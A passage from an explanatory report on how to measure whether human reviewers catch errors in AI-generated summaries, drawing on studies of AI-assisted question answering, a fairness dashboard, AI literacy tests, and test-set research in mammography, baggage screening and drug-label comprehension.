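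Half of the participants also read arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers. The arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who read them did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, which matter most to a reviewer.

In the second study, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into. Those with the list averaged 73% and the others 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

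The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. People can reasonably become a little surer of an answer when they search and find nothing against it. But if they had weighed their findings well, average confidence in the wrong answers would have fallen, because those who found contradictions would have lost more confidence than the others gained. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People did move less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Still, the office can't treat a reviewer's confidence, or a record that she did her research, as evidence that she reviews well.

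Even when people score higher than the AI system, they may not be able to check its answers. In an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model did better on factual questions than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version of their paper, reanalysed the transcripts. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The paper suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't show whether people did this. But the strategy would be enough to beat the model. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and accepts the rest from a system that is right 75% of the time can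 expect to score 80% (20 + 0.75 × 80) without catching a single mistake.

### Planting errors

To see both kinds of decision, the office can mix summaries containing planted errors with ordinary ones, then count how many of the errors each reviewer catches and how many sound summaries she wrongly rejects.

The planted errors should resemble ones the system really makes, since finding a misspelt street name takes little more than patience. They should also differ from the errors in the comprehension test. If both include a son who has moved out, a reviewer may catch the planted error because she remembers the question, and the test will seem to predict review quality better than it does. Whoever judges the reviews shouldn't know anyone's test score, because a manager who expects a high scorer to do well may judge her reviews more leniently.

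Someone also has to check the summaries without planted errors. If the system made a mistake in one, a reviewer who catches it will appear to have rejected a sound summary. The office must remove every planted error before the second official decides the claim, or a family could lose its housing support because of the exercise.

Planting many errors gives a more precise result but makes the work less realistic, because people may search differently when errors are rare. Researchers have studied this problem in radiology and baggage screening. With only ten planted errors, a reviewer who finds eight could have a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

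### Separating skill from suspicion

Testers can combine the two counts using signal detection theory. It assumes that every summary arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, that faulty summaries arouse more on average, and that she rejects a summary when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between her average suspicion of faulty summaries and her average suspicion of sound ones, in standard deviations:

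$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$

The hit rate is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound summaries she rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.20) is −0.84, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.90) is 1.28.

Suppose Amira catches 80% of errors and rejects 20% of sound summaries. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. Ben catches 90% of errors but rejects 50% of sound summaries, so his d′ is 1.28 − 0, or about 1.28. Ben catches more errors because he is quicker to reject. If he raised his threshold until he rejected only 20% of sound summaries, as Amira does, he would catch about 67% of errors.

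The office might still prefer Ben. Out of 1,000 summaries with 50 errors, Amira would catch 40 errors and wrongly reject 190 sound summaries, while Ben would catch 45 and wrongly reject 475. If a missed error can make a family homeless, catching five more errors may be worth wrongly rejecting 285 more sound summaries. Sensitivity doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the office should also look at both counts.

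d′ also can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, but this can mislead when the numbers are small. With 12 faulty and 36 sound summaries, a reviewer who approves everything would get a d′ of about 0.44, although she has shown no ability to tell faulty summaries from sound ones.

### An early warning about convenient tasks

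Researchers in explainable AI have found that a convenient test can give different results from the real task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of evaluating a system's explanations. In some evaluations, people did a proxy task, such as predicting the system's decision, and in others they made actual decisions with the system's help. The proxy task results did not predict the results for actual decisions, and ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people decided.

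That study compared explanations, but the benefits office wants to compare people. Forward simulation could identify the better reviewers even if it is a poor way to choose between two explanations. To find out, the office needs a study that measures each person's understanding and checks it against how well that same person reviews.

### The fairness dashboard

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers, all recruited online. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an AI system suggests vacancies to different groups of job seekers. The researchers invented records for 10,000 candidates and built in disadvantages, such as giving women and people aged 54 or over fewer skills on average. They therefore knew what a careful user should find, much as the benefits office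 knows where it has planted errors.

The dashboard shows four measures of fairness for each group. One is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the group gets suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Another is consistency, which shows whether similar candidates get the same result. The dashboard also combines the four measures into an overall fairness score, and users can change their weights.

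No validated test of understanding existed for such measures, so the researchers wrote one with nine questions, worth 12.5 points in total:

- Fact questions carried 16% of the points. One asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means.
- Simulation questions carried 36%. One asked what would happen to the overall score if one of the four measures got much worse and the others stayed the same.
- Articulation questions, which people answered in their own words, carried 48%. One asked what an overall score of 78% means and where it comes from.

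The multiple-choice questions included an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing. Markers checked written answers against a list of points and deducted marks for wrong statements. For example, a full answer about the overall score said that it indicates fairness, that higher is better, and that it includes the four measures, each with a weight. Two researchers marked 10% of the answers separately and agreed fairly well (0.73 after allowing for chance), and one of them marked the rest.

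Participants took the test after a tutorial and again after about 17 minutes of tasks on the dashboard. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. After the tasks, they also rated their understanding on four statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. These ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with scores on the second test, though with 70 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.47. People who were more familiar with fairness measures tended to rate their understanding higher (a correlation of 0.51), but they didn't do much better on the test (0.20).

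Reviewers had to choose an attribute, such as gender or age, and name the group facing the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 answered unclearly, mostly by writing an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. Neither test predicted who would succeed, and neither did self-rated understanding or how demanding people found the work. The researchers report time on task as the only significant predictor (p = 0.011) and conclude that people need longer with the tool. They don't say how large the effect was, and they didn't assign anyone to spend more time, so careful people may have both worked more slowly and answered better. The people who succeeded were also younger (p = 0.020). If each of them were paired with each of the other participants, the successful one would be younger in about two-thirds of the pairs.

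### Could people find the answer without understanding it?

Verheyden and colleagues think the test failed to predict success because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst. A person can point to the lowest score without knowing what it measures.

The dashboard's design supports this. Its home page lists the three groups that face the most bias, and users can look up the scores for any other group. Most of the test's points were for questions about how the overall score works, which users don't need to know to find the lowest score.

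The wrong answers also support this. Of the 46 people who clearly named a group, 42 (91%) named the right one. Most of the other people gave the wrong kind of answer, so the criterion largely separated those who followed the instruction from those who didn't. There is little reason to expect a test about fairness measures to predict whether people follow an instruction. The test might have predicted performance better on a harder task, such as explaining why a group scores badly.

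But if the answer was visible at a glance, it is less clear why people who took longer did better. They may have needed the time to find the right page or to realise that the question asked for a group. The researchers could test their explanation by hiding the overall scores and the list of worst groups from a random half of participants. If understanding matters only when the answer isn't visible on the screen, test scores should predict success for the participants with the hidden information but not for the others.

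The study may also have been too small to find a link. With 42 people who succeeded and 28 who didn't, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average test scores only if that difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, or 16 percentage points. If the true correlation between understanding and success were 0.20, a study of 70 people would fail to detect it about 60% of the time. The researchers don't estimate how strongly test scores were related to success, so a modest link remains possible.

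The test itself may have been unreliable. It had a multiple-choice question about the impact ratio and an open question that asked people to explain it in their own words. On the first attempt, 40 people chose the right option. Of these, 18 (45%) earned full marks for their explanation and 16 scored zero, even though the options were still on the screen. Of the 30 people who had not chosen the right option, 11 (37%) earned full marks for their explanation. If answers to two questions about the same idea are so weakly related, the total score probably contains a lot of noise, which would make it harder to predict anything from it.

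FairAware is therefore weak evidence that understanding doesn't matter to reviewers, but better evidence that a person can find a problem on a well-designed screen without understanding the measures behind it. An employer whose reviewers only have to report the lowest score may not need a comprehension test.

### A knowledge test that predicted performance

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *GLAT*. Their Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test has 20 multiple-choice questions about AI systems that produce text, images or other content. They started with 25 questions and dropped five that did too little to separate high scorers from low ones. The remaining 20 had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 among 355 students, which indicates good consistency.

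They then checked GLAT against the performance of 83 students from medicine, nursing and other health subjects. The students studied three charts showing how nurses had worked together in a simulated ward, wrote a 100-word response and answered six questions about the charts. They did this first alone, then again with new data and help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Beforehand, the students had taken GLAT and a short test of reading charts, and had rated their own skill with ChatGPT in a questionnaire.

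The researchers used all these measures together to predict how well students did with the chatbot:

| Measure | Change in performance, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 0.22 | 0.040 |
| Self-rated skill with ChatGPT | −0.16 | 0.118 |
| Test of reading charts | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| Performance without the chatbot | 0.10 | 0.367 |

Each figure is the difference in performance for a student who scores one standard deviation higher on that measure and the same on the other three. Together, the four measures accounted for 32% of the variation in performance. The chart-reading test, which was closest to the content of the task, was the best predictor. GLAT predicted performance better than self-rating did, but its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.43.

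General ability could explain part of GLAT's result, since a bright student may have both scored well on GLAT and read the charts well. The researchers tried to adjust for existing skill by including students' performance without the chatbot. But that performance hardly predicted how well the same students did on a nearly identical task minutes later, so it was probably too unreliable to adjust for skill.

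The students were also using a chatbot to understand charts, not reviewing its output, and nobody counted how many of its mistakes they caught. One GLAT question is close to a reviewer's work. It describes an AI summary of a research paper and asks what to do next, and the right answer is to check the summary against the paper. In an earlier trial with 200 students, 72% got this right. But someone can know to check a summary and still not do it, or do it badly.

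Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the GLAT again in *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, with 79 medical and nursing students who wrote about similar charts. Scores predicted how well the students wrote immediately after they lost access to an AI assistant. This is useful for finding students who can work without AI. It also makes general ability a more plausible explanation, because there is no obvious reason why knowledge of AI would help students write without it, unless those who knew more had learned more from the assistant.

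### A questionnaire about checking habits

Asking people about themselves sometimes works. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) details the 13-statement questionnaire that Verí describes, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale. It covers habits such as verifying AI output, as well as whether people want to know how the systems work and think about the wider effects of relying on them.

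The researchers checked the scale against a task that resembles reviewing. A chatbot based on GPT-4o showed 191 adults 12 factual statements, six true and six false. Half of the statements linked to a page with relevant evidence. The rest had a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link. People marked each statement "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure".

Each extra point on the scale was associated with accuracy 6.9 percentage points higher (95% interval about 3.1 to 10.7). The scale accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, about 58% of people in the top half on the scale would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The analysis included no other predictors, so education or general knowledge could explain some of the link.

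The scoring may also account for some of it. "Unsure" always counted as a wrong answer, so someone who knew nothing could expect 50% by guessing but would get 0% by answering "unsure". The scale predicted accuracy most strongly when people had no useful link, with accuracy rising 10.3 percentage points for each extra point on the scale. When they had a useful link, the rise was 3.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lau and colleagues suggest that people with high scores looked for evidence elsewhere, but high scorers may also have been more willing to commit to an answer. Calculating d′ from the statements people did judge would help to separate these explanations, because it distinguishes skill from a general leaning towards one answer.

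An employer would also have trouble using this scale, because reviewers whose jobs depended on the result would have a strong reason to claim that they verify everything. The participants, by contrast, had nothing to gain by exaggerating. In another of the team's samples, scores were unrelated to a measure of how much people try to make a good impression (r = 0.01).

### Does the test add anything?

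If general ability helps people review, a comprehension test can predict performance without measuring understanding of AI outputs. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants four reasoning tests after the main task. Accuracy on the main task correlated at 0.25 with skill with numbers and at 0.15 with skill at judging logical arguments. The other two tests showed no clear link to accuracy, and the first two did not predict it in fuller analyses. Each participant answered only four questions in the main task, so their accuracy depended heavily on luck, and these correlations are probably too low.

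The benefits office should therefore ask how much its test adds to a general one. Suppose the number of seeded errors that reviewers find has a correlation of 0.30 with the comprehension test and 0.25 with a test of numeracy, and the two tests correlate at 0.40. Numeracy alone accounts for about 6% of the variation in errors found (0.25 squared). The two tests together account for:

$\frac{0.30^2 + 0.25^2 - 2(0.30)(0.25)(0.40)}{1 - 0.40^2} \approx 0.11$

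The comprehension test adds about 5 percentage points. If it added nothing, the office could use the numeracy test instead, or neither, but would have no grounds to claim it selects people who understand the summaries.

### How unreliable measures hide a link

Random error in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero, which psychologists call attenuation. For example, a reviewer may lose marks on the test because she slept badly, then do well on the review because she happens to get seeded errors that she finds easy to spot. The more luck affects the two scores, the weaker their correlation, even if understanding and reviewing skill are closely related.

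Testers can estimate what the correlation would be without random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the office finds a correlation of 0.30, and the reliabilities are 0.71 for its test and 0.60 for the count of seeded errors, the corrected correlation is 0.30 ÷ √(0.71 × 0.60), or about 0.46.

That figure describes how understanding relates to reviewing in general. It overstates how well the office's actual test predicts reviewing, because the office has to choose reviewers using scores that contain error. To estimate how well the test predicts reviewing, the office should correct only for the unreliability of the criterion, which gives 0.30 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.39.

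The correction also widens the uncertainty. With 100 reviewers, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.47. After the full correction, the interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.72. The real uncertainty is larger still, because this calculation treats the office's estimates of the two reliabilities as exact. If those estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high.

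It is safer to collect more reliable data than to correct for unreliability afterwards. If ten seeded errors give a reliability of 0.60, twenty similar ones should give about 0.75 (2 × 0.60 ÷ 1.60). The observed correlation would then rise to about 0.34 without any change to the test.

Sometimes reviewers differ so little in accuracy that a test has almost nothing to predict. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants' overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 percentage points. If everyone had the same 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Questions differ in difficulty, which makes the spread from luck smaller, so people may have differed a little in skill. But even a perfect test of understanding would have been poor at predicting who got the highest score.

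### When low scorers are missing

A correlation also shrinks when the people in a study are too alike, a problem known as restricted range. Suppose the office hires only applicants who do well on the test and later compares their scores with the errors they find. It never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Among those it hired, small differences in score may matter little, so the correlation can be weak even if the test is useful.

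If the office selected people only by their test scores, it can estimate the correlation among all applicants:

$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the hired people's scores. If r is 0.20 and u is 2, the estimate is 0.40 ÷ √1.12, or about 0.38.

The formula assumes that each extra mark on the test goes with the same gain in reviewing performance for low scorers as for high scorers. This may not be true, because a reviewer might need a basic grasp of the rules to find any errors but benefit little from knowing more. The office can avoid the assumption by letting low scorers review too for a trial period, with a colleague checking all their work.

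Research samples can have the same problem. Recchia and colleagues recruited freelancers who had already passed a small version of the task. In the FairAware study, human resources workers had to answer at least three of five questions about their field correctly to take part. Both checks kept out careless participants but may also have made the remaining ones more alike than an ordinary group of reviewers.

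### Same-day and later criteria

The students in the first GLAT study, the users of FairAware and the people who filled in Lau and colleagues' scale all took the test and did the task in one sitting. So did the programming students whose understanding of their code was linked to how well they could extend it. Anyone who was tired, distracted or in a hurry that day would probably have done badly on both, which can create a correlation even if understanding has no lasting effect on performance.

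Measuring reviewers' performance later removes most of these temporary influences and is closer to what an employer wants to know. But over several months, reviewers learn from their mistakes, the system changes, and some people leave. Test scores can also change. When Lau and colleagues gave their scale to the same people twice, the scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and, in a different group, 0.65 after two weeks. The benefits office should therefore expect a test to predict reviewing over the next three months less well than reviewing on the same afternoon.

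Managers can also spoil the comparison by acting on the scores. If they coach low scorers and the coaching works, those reviewers will catch up, and the test will appear to have predicted nothing. Managers might give high scorers the hardest files, which would make them look worse than they are. To avoid this, someone outside the team should withhold the scores from managers until the three months are over and give everyone a similar mix of files.

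The office would need about 85 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.20. Few regional offices employ that many, so several would have to run the same test and plant the same errors. They should compare reviewers within each office before combining the results. Otherwise, one office giving its staff more time per case could create a correlation even if there is none within any office.

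## What do professions that already test their reviewers show?

Breast screening resembles the benefits office's work more closely than most jobs do. A radiologist looks at a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and either clears her until the next routine screen or recalls her for more tests. Most images are normal, and missing a cancer can be fatal. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared radiologists' test scores with their results at work. Airport screeners and buyers of non-prescription medicines also take tests that resemble part of a reviewer's job.

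### Mammography test sets

A test set is a fixed collection of past mammograms, and researchers know which of the women had cancer. Radiologists usually get two scores. Sensitivity, or hit rate, is the share of women with cancer whom they recall for more tests. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear.

In *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, Rutter (2000) describes a study in which she and Stephen Taplin gave 113 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer, to 27 radiologists at a large American health care organisation. They compared the results with the same radiologists' clinical work from 1990 to 1994. The correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.41 for specificity but only 0.19 for sensitivity.

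Rutter and Taplin then separated each radiologist's readiness to recall women from the ability to tell cancers from normal images, much as d′ does. The correlation between test and work was 0.22 for readiness and −0.03 for ability, so the test may have identified radiologists who recall many women rather than those who are good at finding cancer. But with so few radiologists, the true correlation for ability could be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.45.

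The criterion was also unreliable. On average, each radiologist had read 1,890 mammograms at work, but only 15 came from women with cancer. One radiologist had a clinical sensitivity of 100% after catching the only cancer they had seen, and another had 50% after missing one of two. The decisions being compared also differed slightly. For clinical work, Rutter and Taplin used the radiologist's final recommendation, which could follow extra images, while on the test, asking for extra images already counted as a recall.

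Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues ran a larger study with 83 radiologists, *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice* (2017). Each radiologist took one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 took a fifth set of 110 about two years later. The sets had either 15 or 30 cancers, and three experts had rated how hard each cancer was to see.

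| Study and test sets | Sensitivity: correlation with work (95% interval) | Specificity: correlation with work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rutter | 0.19 (−0.27 to 0.59) | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.62) |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, all five sets | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.36) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, two sets with 15 cancers, mostly hard to see | 0.46 (0.16 to 0.69) | 0.24 (0.01 to 0.45) |

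At a correlation of 0.15, about 55% of the people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half at work, compared with 50% if test scores and job performance were unrelated. At 0.46, about 65% would be.

Miglioretti and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. One, with 20 radiologists, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between some test scores and some clinical measures, but none for specificity on the test. The other, with 39 British readers, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41. The studies differ on which measures are related, so an employer shouldn't expect to match the highest figure. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, no study had directly checked by 2017 whether correlations of this size were strong enough to identify the radiologists who need more training.

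### Why the link was weak

Luck affects the clinical results a great deal. In the larger study, the radiologists with enough cases to measure sensitivity had seen an average of 26 cancers in the three years before the first test, and their average clinical sensitivity was 87%. If they all had a true sensitivity of 87%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation in their measured results of about 7 percentage points with 26 cancers each, and about 11 points with ten, the minimum for inclusion.

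Easy cases are another reason, because nearly every radiologist gets them right. This may be why the correlation was higher for the two sets with harder cancers. Miglioretti and colleagues are less sure why including fewer cancers would help.

The result for those two sets needs caution, though. More than half of the data came from the fifth set, which the researchers compared with one year of clinical work instead of three. The test and the work were therefore closer together in time, which alone could strengthen the link. Chance is also a serious possibility in groups this small. Among the 15 radiologists who took a set with 30 cancers that were also mostly hard to see, the correlation for sensitivity was −0.51, which, taken literally, would mean that radiologists who did better on the test tended to do worse at work.

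Both studies mostly compared the test with work that radiologists had already done, so they don't establish that scores predict later performance. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* comes closer, linking 41 readers' scores to the change in how many cancers they found per year of screening between two periods around their first test. It reports that this change had a correlation of 0.69 with sensitivity on the test and −0.53 with specificity. The readers who improved most thus tended to be those who had caught more cancers on the test but also recalled more healthy women. Becoming more willing to recall women would raise a reader's detection rate without any gain in skill, because the rate doesn't count false alarms.

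### The same images at work and in a test

Even a test with perfectly chosen images won't match people's work if they behave differently when tested. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, checked for this by giving ten expert readers in Australia 200 cases each from their own past work. A typical set had ten cancers the reader had caught, ten she had missed, 20 false alarms and 160 women correctly cleared.

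The researchers compared each reader's new decisions with the old ones using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.72 when readers worked in their usual clinic and 0.73 when they worked in a laboratory. Five other readers, who read one set twice under identical laboratory conditions, had a W of 0.77 between their two readings.

Soh and colleagues call these levels of agreement reasonable, but W looks high when there are only two readings, because unrelated readings give about 0.5. An ordinary rank correlation is easier to interpret, and for two readings it is roughly:

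$r = 2W - 1$

This gives about 0.44 for the clinic, 0.46 for the laboratory and 0.54 for readers repeating the test. The test setting therefore made only a small difference. Experts disagreed with their own earlier decisions almost as much when nothing had changed.

Soh and colleagues didn't find out whether readers who did well on the test also did well at work compared with their colleagues. Three of the ten readers had significantly higher overall accuracy in the test than at work, and none had significantly lower. By contrast, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found that nine radiologists did better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory, and that they differed less from one another in the clinic. Soh and colleagues point out that readers in that study sometimes had computer assistance in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory.

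An employer can't assume that a reviewer who finds 80% of the errors in a test will find 80% at work, or even know whether the share at work will be higher or lower.

### Baggage screening: ability and knowledge

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether to let each bag through. *The X-ray object recognition test (X-ray ORT)* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) presents a test of the visual abilities this takes. Weapons are harder to recognise when the bag is tightly packed, when other objects lie over them, or when they are seen from an unusual angle.

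The test has 256 X-ray images, and test-takers look only for guns and knives, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2012), a newsletter that two of the test's developers introduce. Most people know what these weapons look like, so people who have never worked at an airport can take the test. A low score more likely means that someone can't pick out a familiar shape in a cluttered image than that they don't know what is forbidden.

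Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement*, pair the object recognition test, which measures visual ability, with a test of knowledge called the prohibited items test. This second test uses a wider range of forbidden objects and shows them fairly clearly, so people who miss one probably don't know what it looks like in an X-ray. The developers expected training to improve this knowledge more than visual ability, so they proposed the object recognition test for choosing whom to hire.

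The natural criterion is threat image projection, which is common at airports because real threats are so rare, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger. During normal work, the system inserts stored images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats into the X-ray images of some passengers' bags. These images are in effect seeded errors, so the airport can count how many each screener detects.

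Hardmeier and colleagues call their test reliable and valid for measuring visual abilities. Using it to hire people also requires evidence that high scorers detect more threats at work. They may well do so, since the test and the projected images both require people to find objects in cluttered bags. But a test limited to guns and knives is weak evidence of whether someone will recognise a bomb, and training after hiring could narrow the gap between high and low scorers. Airports should also be careful about treating projected threats as identical to real ones, because if an inserted image looks artificial, a screener might learn to spot the insertion instead of the threat.

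The benefits office could borrow the idea of testing knowledge and ability separately. It could put the outdated wage into a two-page file, where anyone who knows the rule should notice it, and a similar error into a forty-page file. A reviewer who misses both may need to learn the rule. One who finds only the error in the short file knows the rule but may need more time, a better screen layout or practice at searching.

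### Medicine labels: understanding and behaviour

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether people can safely use a medicine without a doctor's help. It separates three kinds of study:

- In a label comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about hypothetical situations.
- In a self-selection study, the FDA wants to know whether people can apply the label to their own medical situation and correctly decide whether to use the medicine.
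- In an actual-use study, the FDA looks for information on how people will use the medicine.

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) sets out the rules for the first kind. Before the study, the company lists the most important messages and sets a comprehension target for each, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. In one of the FDA's sample questions, Sally is pregnant and wants to take the medicine. Participants say whether that is okay and then answer an open question, because half of those who guess would get the yes-or-no part right.

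The FDA states that the results "do not predict consumer behavior". This is a regulator's rule about what the evidence can support, and the guidance gives no correlation to back it up. But the studies' design makes the reason clear. The question about Sally tells participants that she is pregnant, whereas consumers at home have to recognise the relevant facts about themselves. One man might know that people on blood thinners shouldn't take the medicine but not realise that his morning tablet is a blood thinner. Another might understand that he should stop after ten days but carry on because his back still hurts. Both could get full marks for comprehension, but the first would fail at self-selection and the second at actual use.

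Reviewers can have the same gap, since they may know what to do about a missing doctor's note but not notice that it is missing. The office could follow the FDA's sequence by starting with hypothetical questions, then giving each reviewer real files without pointing out the problem, and finally planting errors in her normal work. If she passes the first stage but fails the second, explaining the rule again is unlikely to help.

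Label comprehension studies also differ from most tests for reviewers because they test the label rather than the reader. Suppose a company's target is for 85% of people to understand a warning, and 352 of 400 people (88%) do. The study would still fail, because the FDA wants the bottom of the 95% confidence interval to be above the target, and here the interval runs from about 84.8% to 91.2%. The company then has to improve the label or run a larger study. It can't exclude the people who got it wrong. The FDA also wants studies to include enough people with low literacy to check their results separately, and to identify them with a validated reading test rather than by their education.

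If a third of the benefits office's reviewers misread the same line of the summary, the office should consider rewriting the line before it retrains the reviewers.

### How rare the errors are

Reviewers may search less carefully when they rarely find anything. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and colleagues, who added 100 mammograms with cancer to the normal workload of six radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When the same cases appeared in a test set in which half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. Other differences between the clinic and the test could have contributed to the gap. However, in a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, 14 radiologists read chest images at five rates of abnormality, and the rate had no effect on their overall accuracy.

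The risk is still serious enough that the office shouldn't use a test in which half the summaries are wrong to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch at work. But a test with a realistic error rate would take too long. If 5% of summaries contain an error, a test with 15 errors needs 300 summaries, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Threat image projection avoids this by spreading the test over ordinary working days, and seeded errors can do the same for reviewers of AI outputs. As the AI system improves and its own errors become rarer, seeding becomes more useful and a short test full of errors becomes less realistic.

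### Whether anyone learns the truth

A missed breast cancer is usually found later. Rutter and Taplin used a cancer registry to see which women were diagnosed within two years. But the records have gaps. In the Australian service that Soh and colleagues studied, a cancer counted as missed only if another reader caught it at the same screening round. If both readers cleared a woman, her case did not count as a miss, even if the next round found a cancer.

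Soh, Lee and colleagues note in *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* that audits use the share of women recalled as a substitute for specificity, although the two don't always measure the same thing. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it judged reviewers by how many summaries they send back.

The truth about AI outputs is often harder to establish. A family that receives too little housing support may appeal, but a family that receives too much has little reason to, so a criterion based on appeals would leave out many errors. A fault in approved code may appear months later, after several other people have changed the same file. When a rater chooses the more helpful of two chatbot answers, there may be no later event to prove her wrong. The housing office can still plant errors or recheck files, but the rater's employer may have nothing better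 than the judgement of experts, who can miss the same things she does.

### Whether the material stays the same

Between 2008 and 2011, Miglioretti and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms from 2000 to 2003. Radiology had begun to move from film to digital images by then, but the older mammograms were still a fair test of whether someone could recognise a tumour.

An AI system's errors can change with each update, so the benefits office can't collect three years of results, as the mammography researchers did. It would have to plant more errors over a shorter time. If the true correlation were only 0.15, as in the larger mammography study, the office would need about 346 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

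### Text that reads well

A mammogram can hide a tumour behind dense tissue, and a baggage X-ray can hide a knife under a laptop, but neither image contains a claim that could be false. When an AI summary wrongly gives the household's income as £1,900, nothing in the wording distinguishes that sentence from the correct ones around it. The reviewer can find the error only by comparing the summary with another document. This is perhaps most like comparing a new mammogram with an older one. In Soh and colleagues' study, agreement with the original decisions was slightly lower (0.69) when readers couldn't see the older images, though a different group of five readers took that version.

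None of these mammography or baggage studies tested how well people find errors in fluent text, so their detection rates and correlations are a poor guide to how reviewers of AI summaries will do. Label comprehension studies do use text, but people reading a medicine label can assume it is true. A reviewer who understands and believes every sentence of the summary would get full marks on a test modelled on those studies, and would still approve the £1,900.

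## When is an established instrument better than a new test?

Established instruments measure general things, such as how well people read, how much they know about AI or how demanding they find a task. To find out whether reviewers understand a particular summary, researchers have to write questions about that summary. A study of reviewers can use both kinds of measure. Similarly, a company that studies a medicine label writes its own questions about the label, but the FDA wants it to use a validated reading test to identify people with low literacy.

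Researchers can go wrong by treating a general score as evidence of something more specific, so they need to know what each instrument measures.

### Thinking style and ability

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. A high score suggests that someone checks their first idea, which is a useful habit for a reviewer. But the puzzles also require arithmetic, and many people have seen them before and may answer from memory without reflecting.

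Numeracy tests measure how well people work with numbers such as percentages and probabilities. A reviewer needs some numeracy to subtract £400 from £1,900, but a numeracy test can't show whether she noticed that the son had moved out.

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own views and to change one's mind. People rate themselves on statements about these habits, so their scores may partly reflect how they like to see themselves.

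These measures are useful for describing the people in a study, or for checking whether general ability explains their comprehension scores. They don't include questions about AI outputs, so they can't show that a reviewer understands one.

### Do open-minded people judge AI errors better?

Thinking style could still predict who reviews well. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied this by recruiting 214 people online in the UK and US to review AI work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw a plan written by the language model GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

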